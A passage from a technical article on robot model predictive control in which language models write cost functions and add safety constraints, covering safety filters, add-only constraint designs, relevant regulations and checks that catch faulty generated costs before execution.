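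The multiplier depends on the cost and the situation. Jerez and colleagues note that engineers generally don't know its largest value in advance and find a sufficient penalty by tuning. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) gives a formula for the smallest sufficient penalty but explains that the formula is hard to evaluate even for a fixed cost. If a language model rewrites the cost every few minutes, a penalty tuned for the old cost may be too small for the new one.

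A penalty can fail to enforce the constraint even when its weight exceeds the multiplier, because free-form cost code need not produce a convex cost. For example, the model might write −1/(d + 0.01), which rewards closeness. At 0.5 metres, the slope is about 3.8, well below the penalty weight of 10. But the total cost is about −2 there and −95 at d = 0, where the code contributes −100 and the penalty adds 5, so the lowest-cost motion goes through the person. Whether the robot does this depends on where the solver starts its search.

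### Making a soft constraint hold

The designer can bound the size of the model's cost, and with a template, the gate can do this. If the path weight is fixed at 1, the clearance weight is between 0 and 3, and the target isn't negative, then the slope at the limit is at most 4, so a penalty of 10 is always enough.

With free-form code, the software can divide the generated cost by its steepest slope. If the resulting slope is at most 1 everywhere below 0.5 metres, moving closer to the person lowers the generated cost by at most 1 per metre, while the penalty adds 10. A violation therefore raises the total cost, even if the generated cost isn't convex. But the software has to find the steepest slope reliably. A check at a few sample points could miss a narrow spike, and a real cost depends on every state in the plan, not just a single distance.

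Martinez-Baselga and colleagues divide the ratings by their mean, which limits the weights in the cost function but not the terms themselves. With five terms, no weight can exceed 5, yet the model could still write a factor of 1,000 into a term's code.

Choosing an enormous penalty makes the problem harder to solve, because tiny changes in the plan then cause huge changes in the cost. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* points out that the penalty can become so large that the solver can no longer detect differences in the original cost.

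A better solution is to minimize constraint violations before considering the task cost. Wabersich and Zeilinger describe a method that runs two optimizations in each cycle. The first ignores the task and finds the smallest total violation that the robot can achieve. The second minimizes the task cost, with the permitted violations fixed at the values from the first. When an admissible plan exists, the permitted violation is zero and the constraint works like a hard one. When none exists, for instance because someone has stepped within 0.3 metres of the robot, the solver still returns a plan. Because the first optimization ignores the task, no weight in the language model's cost can increase the permitted violation.

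This simple version doesn't guarantee that the robot will return to a state from which it can satisfy all its constraints. Wabersich and Zeilinger propose a stronger version that tightens the constraints step by step along the plan and adds a condition at the end. They prove that this version returns the robot to such a state if the predictions are correct, and they demonstrate it on a simulated vehicle. Both versions require two optimizations per cycle, but the first optimization can run in parallel with the rest of the controller because it depends only on the robot's current state.

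A designer who can't run two optimizations should keep the constraints that protect people hard and provide a fallback for cycles in which the optimizer finds no plan. Constraints that protect only comfort or efficiency can be soft.

### Sixty runs in a corridor

In corridor simulations by Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, a hard constraint prevented collisions while a language model set the cost. The table gives the averages over ten runs for each instruction, with the standard deviation of the distance in brackets.

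| Additional instruction | Smallest distance to a pedestrian | Speed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 m (0.04) | 2.49 m/s | 14.1 s |
| "Drive quickly" | 0.19 m (0.06) | 2.56 m/s | 13.7 s |
| "Drive carefully" | 0.15 m (0.04) | 1.38 m/s | 24.1 s |
| A factory without humans | 0.33 m (0.05) | 2.55 m/s | 13.8 s |
| A hospital | 0.25 m (0.06) | 1.41 m/s | 23.6 s |
| At least 1.5 m from pedestrians | 1.16 m (0.20) | 1.74 m/s | 19.8 s |

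The absence of collisions is encouraging, particularly because the robot predicted that pedestrians would keep a constant velocity, while the simulated pedestrians followed a model of how people in a crowd influence one another. But 60 runs without a collision are statistically compatible with a true collision rate of almost 5% per run. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues' published optimization problem also has no terminal set, so it doesn't guarantee recursive feasibility.

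The spread is small, so the smaller gap under "Drive carefully" is probably not due to chance. The robot also kept further away when the instruction described a factory without humans than when it described a hospital. The cost had no clearance term, so the model could adjust for caution only through speed, smoothness and closeness to the path.

These distances must be the gaps between the edges of the robot and the pedestrian, because 0.15 metres between their centres would have been a collision. The constraint only prevented contact, so it allowed the robot to come within 0.15 metres of the pedestrian. Engineers who want to guarantee a gap of 0.5 metres have to write that distance into the constraint.

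All 60 runs used sensible instructions. A more demanding test would run the controller with deliberately harmful costs, such as one that rewards closeness to people, and count how often the robot touches someone.

### Safety filters and separate safety controllers

A designer can also enforce the constraints after the optimizer has chosen an action. The predictive safety filter that Wabersich and Zeilinger proposed in 2018 receives the proposed action and solves a small optimization problem:

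```
minimize     ‖u_proposed − u_0‖
subject to   the prediction model and all constraints
             the last state of the plan lies in S
```

The filter looks for a plan that starts with the proposed action, satisfies the constraints and ends in the terminal set. If it finds one, it sends the action to the robot unchanged. Otherwise, it sends the nearest action that starts such a plan.

The filter works regardless of how the controller produces its proposal. Wabersich and Zeilinger designed it for reinforcement learning and point out that it could also correct a human driver. It therefore suits free-form code, where an engineer can't be sure that the generated program leaves the optimizer's constraints intact. In that case, the filter should run in a separate process that the generated code can't write to, and the motors should accept commands only from the filter.

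If a controller already has reliable hard constraints, a safety filter that uses the same model and sensors adds little, because both fail if the camera misses a person. Wang, Jordana and colleagues also criticize safety filters as short-sighted, because they correct one action at a time and leave the controller following a plan it can't carry out. An optimizer that includes the constraints can plan a smooth detour from the start.

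A filter also doesn't improve the objective. If the model has reversed the sign of the clearance term, the controller keeps steering towards the person until the filter stops it at the 0.5-metre limit. Wabersich and Zeilinger say that the filter keeps the system safe but may not control it well, for example in terms of comfort. Frequent corrections are a useful warning, so the software could count them and restore the old cost function if they become much more frequent after a change.

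Many filters depend on an accurate prediction model, so they are vulnerable to the same errors as MPC. The 2018 filter can use a learned model that estimates its own uncertainty, in which case it guarantees safety with a chosen probability. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) continues this work with neural network models.

On a mobile robot, a certified safety controller typically consists of a laser scanner and a small dedicated computer that stops the motors when something enters a protected area. It doesn't plan, and it doesn't depend on the software that runs the optimizer or the language model. Engineers set the area, lock the settings with a password and use a checksum to detect changes.

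The protected area has to cover the robot's stopping distance. At 1 metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 0.7 metres to stop, so leaving a final gap of 0.5 metres requires an area that extends 1.2 metres ahead. This controller is crude, and a large protected area would make the robot stop constantly in a busy corridor. It works best as a last resort behind an optimizer that normally keeps the robot clear of obstacles.

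### Legal and standards requirements

European law will require manufacturers to protect some of these limits. The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive and, in its corrected 2023 text, applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must establish the limits of a machine's safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A design that lets a language model lower the minimum distance to people would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

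The regulation has further requirements for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Such a system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. It must record data about safety-related decisions, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. Lawyers could disagree about whether a controller is self-evolving if the language model never changes but keeps rewriting the cost function. A designer can enforce the movement space with a hard constraint. The defined task is harder to enforce if users can ask for anything the model can express in code.

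Manufacturers also need an outside assessment when a self-evolving machine learning system performs a safety function. If the language model writes only the cost function and a separate, fixed controller performs the safety functions, the manufacturer has a good argument that this requirement doesn't apply to the language model.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, states the requirements for safety functions in more detail than the previous edition. It also includes rules, previously in a separate document, for people working next to robots. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 the complete application. One permitted method is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot must stop before a person can reach it. The required distance accounts for how far the person can walk while the robot reacts and brakes, how far the robot travels in that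 time, and measurement errors.

The robot in the previous example needs 1.2 seconds to stop, and a person approaching at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.92 metres in that time. Adding the robot's own 0.7 metres gives more than 2.6 metres before any allowance for errors, so a fixed limit of 0.5 metres would not be enough for an industrial robot that relies on this method. The limit has to grow with speed, so raising the reference speed, even within its permitted range, increases the distance that the safety controller must enforce. The standard doesn't cover robots that serve the public, so a hospital's delivery robot needs a different one.

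### Harms that no listed constraint describes

A constraint can only refer to quantities that the controller measures and predicts. In the coffee experiment, Wang, Jordana and colleagues limited the joint accelerations because fast movements would spill the coffee. The controller has no variable for coffee, so without those limits, a plan that emptied the cup would have been allowed. Their obstacle constraint applies only to the end of the arm, so a plan in which the elbow hits the obstacle would satisfy it.

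The constraint has the same gap in a corridor. Suppose a patient is walking, connected by a tube to a drip stand a little over a metre away. Because the constraint treats the patient and the stand as separate obstacles, a narrow robot could pass between them at the required distance from both and catch the tube. Engineers could forbid this only if the robot's perception system recognizes that the two are connected.

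Other harms depend on what the robot's movement means to people. A robot with a camera might stop outside a bathroom, or pass a sleeping patient forty times in one night, while staying within its position and speed limits. A robot could also keep the required distance while delivering one patient's medicine to another.

Engineers can add a constraint for each harm they foresee, but every constraint removes motions the robot may need in other situations. A rule against stopping near a bathroom door would prevent the robot from waiting there for someone who has asked it for help.

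## Letting the model add constraints but not remove them

A robot arm shouldn't carry a full cup of water over a laptop, but a fixed rule against moving any object over the laptop would also stop it from carrying a dry sponge. Engineers can't foresee every such combination of objects and places. A language model can add the constraint when the robot picks up the cup, because it is common knowledge that spilt water can ruin electronics. The designer can use this knowledge and still protect the engineers' fixed constraints by letting the model add to them but never change or delete them.

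### Why an addition can't permit a forbidden motion

Let S be the set of motions that satisfy the engineers' constraints, and let A_1 to A_n be the sets that satisfy each of the model's additions. The controller may choose only motions that belong to all of these sets:

```
allowed  =  S ∩ A_1 ∩ ... ∩ A_n  ⊆  S
```

This holds because a motion in the intersection belongs to every set being intersected, including S, no matter how many constraints the model adds or how badly it writes them.

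In the example of the robot passing a person, equal weights give a clearance of 1.0 metre. If the model adds d ≥ 1.2 to the fixed condition d ≥ 0.5, the robot passes at 1.2 metres. If the model adds d ≥ 0.3 by mistake, the limit of 0.5 still applies. The software has to store the two conditions separately, because if 1.2 replaces 0.5, a later 0.3 can replace 1.2.

The rule limits what the model can permit, but the model can still force the robot to act in a particular way. If the model adds d ≤ 0.5, the robot must keep a clearance of exactly 0.5 metres, the closest the engineers allow, whatever the weights in the cost. A designer can prevent this by restricting the form of the additions. In *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025), GPT-4o fills in a template with five fields: the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance, a maximum speed and a maximum turning rate. The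 model can use these fields to keep a wheeled robot away from things or slow it down, but not to make it approach anything. The software then calculates a safety margin for each constraint and uses the smallest, which can never exceed the margin for the fixed ones.

### NARRATE

*NARRATE* (Ismail, Arbues et al., 2024) gives the model much more freedom. GPT-4 first splits an instruction for a robot arm into sub-tasks. For each sub-task, a second call writes an objective and constraints as CasADi formulas. An MPC then uses these to plan the gripper's path. The controller moves on to the next sub-task when the objective's value is low enough or has stopped falling, or when time has run out.

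Suppose the gripper has to move above a blue cube without hitting a red or a green one. The model writes an objective that penalizes distance from a point above the blue cube, and a constraint to avoid each of the other two cubes. When two arms carry a frying pan by its handles, the model adds a constraint that keeps the distance between the grippers fixed.

Ismail and colleagues ran six simulated tasks 50 times each, and repeated them with a version in which the model wrote only the objective:

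| Task | Success, objective only | Success, with constraints | Collision failures, objective only | Collision failures, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack four cubes | 50% | 92% | 48% | 2% |
| Arrange cubes in an L | 24% | 58% | 66% | 12% |
| Build a pyramid | 32% | 76% | 58% | 2% |
| Clean a pan | 64% | 62% | 10% | 4% |
| Move a wet sponge (two arms) | 64% | 68% | 18% | 16% |
| Cook a steak (two arms) | 0% | 30% | 50% | 30% |

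On average, the constraints raised the success rate from 39% to 64% and cut collision failures from 42% to 11%. Most of the remaining failures came from poor plans, such as putting the steak in the pan but never moving the pan to the stove.

The engineers' software always added two constraints that the model could not change. One kept the gripper above the table surface, and the other limited the gripper's speed. Avoiding the cubes, the pan and the other arm depended entirely on the model. NARRATE therefore follows the add-only rule, but its two fixed constraints rule out very little. The engineers could not have forbidden all contact with the cubes, because the arm has to grasp them.

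The printed example shows how little the fixed set of constraints covers. Read literally, its objective is minimized one cube's width below the blue cube instead of above it. This is probably a misprint, but if the model made the same mistake, the fixed constraint would protect the table and nothing would protect the blue cube. The constraints for the other cubes also leave gaps. They keep the gripper's reference point half a cube's width from each cube's centre, which excludes it only from a sphere that fits inside the cube and leaves the corners unprotected.

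On a real arm, stacking succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, and all three failures were collisions. Ismail and colleagues describe many of the real-world collisions as mild and attribute them to position errors of up to a centimetre. They acknowledge that nothing verifies the model's constraints, so safe execution isn't guaranteed.

### A filter that knows what the robot is holding

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a stronger fixed set of constraints. Its safety filter corrects the commands that a human operator or a learned program sends to a robot arm. The engineers supply constraints that stop the arm from hitting its surroundings or itself and from exceeding its joint limits. GPT-4o adds constraints that depend on the object in the gripper.

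The software builds a three-dimensional map of the scene from 50 to 200 camera images with depth measurements and labels the objects in it. It then prompts GPT-4o about each object in turn. For a laptop, the questions are whether it would be unsafe to hold the cup above, under or around it, whether the arm should be more careful nearby, and whether the arm may rotate the cup. The software repeats the spatial questions several times and takes the majority answer.

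If the answer is that "above" is unsafe, the software copies the laptop's measured points upwards, beyond the arm's reach, and fits a smooth shape around the original and the copy. This creates a forbidden column over the laptop. Let h be a measure of the gripper's margin to the column, positive outside it and zero at its edge. The filter sends the joint speeds closest to the commanded ones that satisfy

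```
dh/dt ≥ −α(h)
```

where α is zero at h = 0 and grows with h. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, and at the edge it may not shrink at all. In one demonstration, α was h² normally and h²/4 when the arm had to be careful, so the careful arm could use up its remaining margin only a quarter as fast. The model's call for caution can also slow the approach to the fixed collision limits, but it can't speed it up.

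Brunke and colleagues compared the generated constraints with a reference list of more than 50. When GPT-4o produced all the constraints for a scene in one reply, it found 78% of those on the list, and only 29% of its constraints were correct. With separate questions, it found 99%, and 60% of its constraints were correct. The other 40% were unnecessary, but in an add-only design this is a less serious error than missing a constraint. An unnecessary constraint takes away some of the robot's freedom, whereas a missing one may lead to a damaged laptop. The researchers adjusted the prompt until it reached the accuracy they wanted on a validation set, so results may be worse in unfamiliar scenes.

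In the main experiment, an operator steered the arm through 40 movements per method, five for each combination of scene and object. The table gives the share of time in which the arm violated a constraint in five of the eight combinations:

| Scene | Object held | No filter | Fixed constraints only | With the model's additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Books | Cup of water | 70% | 65% | 0% |
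| Laptop and books | Cup of water | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Lit candle | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Knife | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The zero violation counts show that the filter enforces the constraints it receives, but not that GPT-4o found every hazard, because a constraint it never generated can't count as violated. Brunke and colleagues implemented the ban on rotating the cup only as a penalty in the cost function, to reduce the chance that the optimization problem would have no solution. The penalty reduced the median rotation speed by 75%, but the arm could still tilt the cup.

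In a user study on transporting a bottle, the filter didn't slow operators down. They completed 132 tasks an hour with it and 120 without it. Without the filter, they violated constraints 5% of the time.

### Turning "what not to do" into a function

A camera can't detect every hazard, so a person has to explain some of them in words. *Don't Do That!* (Seffo, Djuhera and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for these hazards called STPR. The user states what the robot must avoid and gives the relevant numbers, such as the position and heat of a fireplace. A language model, usually Llama-3.1-70B, writes a Python function that returns `True` for every forbidden point in space. The software samples 1,000 of these points and adds them to the map as imaginary obstacles. A standard path planner then looks for the shortest route that avoids both real and imaginary obstacles. The function can only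 remove free space, so STPR follows the add-only rule even though it uses a path planner instead of an MPC.

Seffo and colleagues ran four simulated tasks ten times each. The robot had to stay out of a security camera's view, avoid a hidden hole, keep out of a kitchen with an animal in it, and keep its distance from a hot fireplace. The camera and kitchen tasks had no permitted route, so the right response was to refuse. STPR gave the right response every time. When GPT-4o drew the route itself on an annotated floor plan, it always avoided the hole but failed every run of the other three tasks. In the camera and kitchen tasks, it returned forbidden routes instead of refusing.

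Constraints have an advantage over costs because they let the planner reject every route. Seffo and colleagues point out that a cost map can give a dangerous route a high cost, but if every route has a high cost, the planner still takes the one with the lowest.

Even with a correct function, the planner can choose a forbidden route, because it rejects a position only if a sampled point lies within the robot's radius. With 100 points instead of 1,000, it planned forbidden routes past the camera and the fireplace. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-1B, couldn't write a usable function for any of the four situations. STPR also took 12 to 18 seconds per request, mostly waiting for the model's reply, so it suits instructions given before the robot sets off better than warnings given while it moves.

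### When the additions leave no motion

Suppose the robot has to pass between two people who stand 2 metres apart. A fixed constraint keeps it at least 0.5 metres from each person, so its distance d from the first person can be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 metres. Both people then ask it to stay at least 1.2 metres away. The first request limits d to between 1.2 and 1.5 metres, and the second limits it to between 0.5 and 0.8 metres. Each request is reasonable, but no value of d satisfies both.

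Feng and colleagues measured how often added constraints kept a simulated wheeled robot from reaching its goal. With combinations such as avoiding a table and driving slowly on the carpet, the robot reached the goal and obeyed every constraint in 11 of 15 trials (73%), and ran out of time in 3 (20%). With vague warnings, such as "Fruits can fall from the trees", it never violated a constraint but ran out of time in 4 of 10 trials (40%). Two of those timeouts occurred because the system had marked too large an area as forbidden, and the other two because the safety filter kept overriding the planner although a route existed. The samples are small, but they show that a robot can obey every constraint and still often fail to reach its goal.

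The engineers need to decide where a stop is acceptable before they make it the response to every conflict. Stopping is usually harmless for a wheeled robot in an empty corridor, but a robot that stops in a doorway during a fire blocks the way out, and one that stops on a road may be hit from behind. An arm that freezes while holding a hot pan leaves the pan where someone may touch it. A drone can't stop its motors in the air without falling.

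A new constraint can also arrive too late. If the robot is already passing at 0.8 metres when the model adds d ≥ 1.2, it violates the constraint at once, and the solver may find no plan. Seffo and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the robot never starts in a forbidden region. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), which studies a robot that derives constraints from its camera images while it drives, similarly assumes that no update will mark the robot's current position as unsafe. The camera and the model therefore have to recognize a hazard before the robot reaches it. A fast robot will sometimes break that assumption if the model takes seconds to reply.

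The more constraints the model adds, the more likely they are to conflict. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) describes a system that stores constraints in a library and uses a small trained model to select the few that apply to the current task and surroundings. This reduces unnecessary restrictions, but the selector may leave out a necessary one.

### Additions that give false assurance

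A person who asks for more distance and is told "understood" will probably rely on getting it, even if the added constraint does nothing. If the model writes d ≥ 0.12 instead of d ≥ 1.2, the addition has no effect because the fixed limit is stricter. If it reverses the inequality and writes d ≤ 1.2, the robot still passes at its usual 1.0 metre, so nobody notices. The error becomes visible only when the weights would otherwise make the robot pass at more than 1.2 metres. At a ratio of 9, the robot would have passed at 1.8 metres, but the reversed constraint reduces that to 1.2.

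Software can catch the first error by checking whether an addition excludes anything the fixed constraints allow, and can tell the user if it doesn't. A template with only a minimum distance prevents the second error. Feng and colleagues also instruct the model to ask when a request is ambiguous. In 60 attempts to translate instructions, GPT-4o produced the correct constraint 52 times and asked for clarification the other 8 times.

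A correct constraint can still fail if the robot misidentifies an object. The fixed collision constraints of Brunke and colleagues depend only on an object's measured shape, but the ban on holding water above a laptop also depends on the right label. If the software labels the laptop as a book, the arm won't hit it but may well spill water on it.

In *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2024), a person checks each new constraint. A language model translates an English rule, such as entering the living room before the bathroom, into a formula of linear temporal logic, a notation for conditions on the order of events. After an expert confirms the formula, the software joins it to the existing ones with a logical "and" and stops the robot before it takes a step that would violate any of them. Checking a formula is easier than writing one, but the expert has to know the notation.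 This method works better for rules that a factory sets once than for remarks made to a moving robot.

None of these checks detects a constraint that the model omitted. In an add-only design, the robot may still do anything that neither the model's constraints nor the fixed ones forbid. Ravichandran and colleagues use a stricter default: the robot may enter only areas that the model has labeled safe, such as the floor, minus those it has labeled unsafe, such as the surroundings of a wet-floor sign. Areas without a label are therefore off limits. But the model's output can now add permissions as well as remove them, so if it labels a staircase safe, the robot may drive onto it. Intersecting the model's safe areas with a fixed set of allowed areas would restore the add-only guarantee.

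### Relaxing only the additions

When the constraints conflict, the controller can give up some of those the model added and keep all the fixed ones. Lee, Kim and Ames (2023) provide a method for this in *Hierarchical Relaxation of Safety-critical Controllers*. They rank the constraints, enforce the top one strictly and let the robot violate the others as little as possible, in order of importance. They tested the method on a four-legged robot that had to walk to a goal through regions of varying danger.

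A designer can rank all the engineers' constraints above the model's. For the two people who both want 1.2 metres, minimizing the sum of the squared violations gives each person 1.0 metre if their requests rank equally. If the first person's request ranks higher, the robot passes her at 1.2 metres and the other person at 0.8 metres.

The controller has to rank fixed constraints above added ones. Suppose the second person asks for 1.8 metres, which would require the robot to pass within 0.2 metres of the first. If the software minimizes one sum of squared violations covering both this request and the fixed limit of 0.5 metres, the robot passes 0.35 metres from the first person and breaks the fixed limit. If the fixed limit ranks first, the robot stays 0.5 metres from the first person and the second gets 1.5 metres.

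Loosening or removing an addition can't break an engineer's limit. Without A_1, the robot may choose from S ∩ A_2 ∩ ... ∩ A_n, which still lies inside S. But if the limit of 0.5 metres drops to 0.3, a pass at 0.4 metres is allowed because no other constraint rules it out.

If the fixed constraints are recursively feasible, removing a constraint the model added also can't leave the solver without a plan, because every plan the robot followed under the added constraints also satisfied the fixed ones. Adding a constraint might rule out every plan, so the software should check that a feasible plan exists before activating each addition, and keep a backup plan computed under the fixed constraints alone.

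But removing a constraint that the model added guarantees only that the robot stays within the limits the engineers wrote. If the robot relaxes the ban on carrying water over the laptop, it can ruin the laptop while still satisfying every fixed constraint. Some added constraints can be relaxed slightly, such as keeping a distance of 1.0 metre instead of 1.2, but holding a cup even slightly over the keyboard is unacceptable. When even a small violation is unacceptable, the robot should stop and ask if it can do so safely, and relax the constraint only when stopping would be worse.

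### Expiry and release

Each added constraint needs a condition for ending it. If someone asks for more distance because she is carrying a sleeping baby, the robot shouldn't still be detouring around her a week later. An expiry time is simple, but it may pass while the hazard remains, so it is often better to tie the constraint to its cause. In the filter of Brunke and colleagues, the arm may not pass over the laptop while holding the cup, but it may while holding a sponge. This requires the robot to recognize correctly what it is holding.

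Feng and colleagues cap the number of active instructions but don't specify what happens when the list is full. If the software silently dropped the oldest instruction, someone could keep relying on a constraint that no longer existed. It would be safer to refuse the new instruction until a person chooses one to remove.

A user may also want to remove an added constraint early. If the language model decides what "never mind the cup" refers to, it can remove the wrong constraint. The software can instead list the active additions in words generated from the template and let a person remove one by pressing a button. It can also record who asked for each addition, so that a passer-by can't remove the distance a nervous patient requested.

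Users often want to adjust an added constraint rather than remove it. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) let a person nudge the robot in the right direction, with an emergency stop available. After each nudge, the software updates a safety constraint inside the MPC, using only the direction of the correction and not its size. A few tens of corrections were enough in their experiments, which included a real robot arm pouring water. They also prove an upper limit on the number of corrections needed, and the method reports when no constraint of the chosen form fits what the person wants. If the adjustable constraint only adds to a fixed one, a mistaken nudge can bring the robot closer than the user intended, but never closer than the engineers' fixed constraint allows.

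## Checking a generated cost before the robot runs it

Hard constraints and safety filters limit the damage a wrong cost function can do, but the robot still follows it. A pre-execution check is a test that a generated cost must pass before the robot acts on it. The fastest checks take milliseconds, while a simulation or a human review takes seconds or minutes, so the software should run the checks from fastest to slowest and stop at the first failure.

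| Check | A fault it catches | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing and permitted symbols | A call to a network function | A wrong sign |
| Units | A distance subtracted from a squared distance | Centimetres instead of metres |
| Required terms | No term for people | A term that attracts the robot to people |
| Finite values and slopes | Division by zero | A smooth formula with the wrong target |
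| Probe states | A reversed clearance term | Faults at distances that no probe covers |
| Feasibility | Constraints that no motion satisfies | A feasible motion that nobody wants |
| Simulated runs | A robot that parks in an empty corner | Situations missing from the simulation |
| Review by a person or a second model | A misunderstood instruction | Mistakes that the reviewer shares |

### Checks that only read the formula

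A parser that accepts only listed variables and functions can also reject every number except exponents and a few tiny constants. This would catch suspicious numbers such as the fixed safe distance in one of the sixty generated costs. The software can then prompt the model to replace the rejected number with a named parameter.

If every variable has a unit, the parser can also work out the unit of each part of the formula and reject one that adds metres to square metres. The terms of a cost usually have different units, such as square metres for a squared path deviation and m²/s² for a squared speed error, so each weight needs a unit that turns its term into a plain number. The unit check doesn't detect a change of scale, because centimetres and metres are both lengths. A path term written as (100·d)², which converts the deviation d from metres to centimetres, therefore passes, although the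 rule against unexplained numbers would catch the 100.

A check for required terms is most useful when the requirement depends on the instruction. If the instruction mentions a person but the cost has no variable for any person's position, the cost can't do what the speaker asked. The check catches a missing clearance term, but not one that is multiplied by zero.

### Finite values and probe states

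Next, the software calculates the cost and its slope at a few hundred states, including extreme ones such as zero distance, a standstill and a room with nobody in it, and rejects any cost with an infinite or undefined result. If the model leaves out the ε in an inverse term such as 1/(d² + ε), the cost is infinite at d = 0. The solver may well start its search there, because the straight path leads through the person. The weights need the same check, because dividing by the mean rating gives 0/0 if the model rates the importance of every term as 0.

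A probe is a pair of states where the engineers know which one should have the lower cost. In the example of the robot passing a person, the clearance term (d − 2)² is 2.25 at 0.5 metres and 0 at 2 metres, so being close costs more and the probe passes. With a minus sign in front, the values are −2.25 and 0, so being close costs less and the probe fails.

The two states must be the same in every other respect. In the running example, a robot that moves away from the person also leaves its path. The correct cost at equal weights, d² + (d − 2)², therefore rises from 2.5 at 0.5 metres to 4 at 2 metres, and a probe that compared the whole cost while moving the robot would reject it. The software should instead keep the robot on its path at its reference speed and place the person first 0.5 metres and then 2 metres from the path.

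Probes of the whole cost are still useful for checking how the terms balance. With equal weights the best clearance is 1 metre, so 1 metre should cost less than either 0.5 or 2:

| Cost function | 0.5 m | 1 m | 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Clearance term reversed | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Clearance term missing | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| Path deviation in centimetres | 2,502.25 | 10,001 | 40,000 |
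| Clearance in centimetres | 22,500.25 | 10,001 | 4 |
| Target of 0.2 m instead of 2 m | 0.34 | 1.64 | 7.24 |

The probe rejects all five faulty costs, but it can also reject a correct cost when the user asks for a different balance between the clearance and path weights. If the user wants the clearance weight to be nine times the path weight, the values are 20.5, 10 and 4, and the cost fails. Engineers can therefore use this probe only for requests that shouldn't change the balance.

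Even the simpler probe rules out some legitimate tasks. Two of the six instructions in the cost-writing test, "Minimize the distance to the closest human" and "Follow the closest human", require a cost that is lower near people. A cost for following someone at 1.2 metres also fails, because (d − 1.2)² is lower at half a metre (0.49) than at 2 metres (0.64). When a cost fails, the software can ask, "This will make the robot approach people. Is that what you want?"

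Alternatively, a separate call to the language model can supply the expected ranking. Choosing between 0.5 and 2 metres is easier than writing a formula, so this should expose many coding mistakes. The check won't help if the model misinterprets the instruction, because the ranking and the cost will then be wrong in the same way.

Probes also miss faults outside the distances they cover. A target clearance of 1,000 metres passes the test at 0.5 and 2 metres, since 2 metres is slightly closer to the target. A limit on the target catches this more reliably than additional probes would.

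### The safe-distance term in print

The cost that Martinez-Baselga and colleagues print for "Go to the goal while keeping a safe distance from humans" is a good test case, because it contains two faults:

```
J_sd = (‖o − p‖² − d_safe)²     if ‖o − p‖² − d_safe > 0
J_sd = 0                        otherwise
```

In the formula, o is the position of the nearest person and p is the position of the robot. The formula compares a squared distance with an unsquared one, and it applies the penalty when the robot is *farther* away than the limit. The middle column shows its values for a safe distance of 1.5 metres. The last column shows a term that would keep the robot away, (d_safe − d)² whenever d is less than d_safe.

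| Distance to the person | Printed term | A term that keeps the robot away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 m | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 m | 0.56 | 0 |
| 2.0 m | 6.25 | 0 |
| 3.0 m | 56.25 | 0 |

As printed, the term lets the robot come as close as the collision constraint allows and penalizes it for moving away. Squaring the safe distance corrects the units, but the term still penalizes moving away. Reversing the condition without squaring the safe distance makes the term penalize closeness, but the penalty then stops at 1.22 metres instead of 1.5.

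This may well be a misprint. The same paragraph mixes up the labels for the instructions to maximize and minimize distance to a person, and both errors appear in the 2024 preprint and the final 2025 version. The simulated robot also kept much further from pedestrians when told to stay 1.5 metres away, which the printed term wouldn't make it do. Its average distance of 1.16 metres is close to the 1.22 metres at which the term would stop pushing it away if only the condition were corrected, but a compromise with the path terms could produce the same figure.

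If a model did write this term, most of the quick checks would accept it. It uses only permitted symbols, and the full cost includes the required terms for speed, acceleration and turning. Its values are finite, and its two branches meet smoothly, with a value and slope of zero. The unit check would reject it for subtracting metres from square metres. The probe would reject it because the term's cost is 0 at 0.5 metres and 6.25 at 2 metres.

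A test with a safe distance of 1 metre would not reveal the unit error, because 1 squared is still 1. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues used that distance in their laboratory demonstration. Probes should therefore use settings other than 0 and 1.

Checking only whether the model changes the right numbers would miss both faults. For "Take more distance to humans", the researchers counted a reply as correct if it adjusted the parameters in the intended direction. The model's reply passed because it raised both the safe distance and the weight of the term. But with the term as printed, a higher weight would pull the robot harder towards the person.

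### Solving the problem before activating it

A second copy of the solver can test the new cost from a dozen recorded states while the robot keeps driving under the old cost. The software accepts the new cost only if, within one control cycle, the solver finds a plan that satisfies the constraints. This test rejects costs that are too steep or irregular for the solver. If the model has also added constraints, the test shows whether they conflict in any of the recorded states.

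It also helps to examine the resulting plans, because a cost that falls without limit as the robot drives away tends to produce a plan that is admissible but runs to the edge of the horizon.

PRoC3S, which Curtis, Kumar and colleagues presented in 2024, relies on a feasibility test for robot arms. The language model writes a program for a sequence of actions but leaves continuous values, such as positions, open. A solver then looks for values that let the arm reach each position, avoid collisions and leave objects in stable arrangements. If it finds none, the software prompts the model for a different program. This approach suits language models, which often choose a sensible sequence but poor numbers. Passing the test doesn't establish that the sequence is what the user wanted.

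### Simulated runs

A simulation can reveal problems that develop over time, such as the robot parking in a corner or never releasing an object. Probes can't show these problems because each one covers a single moment.

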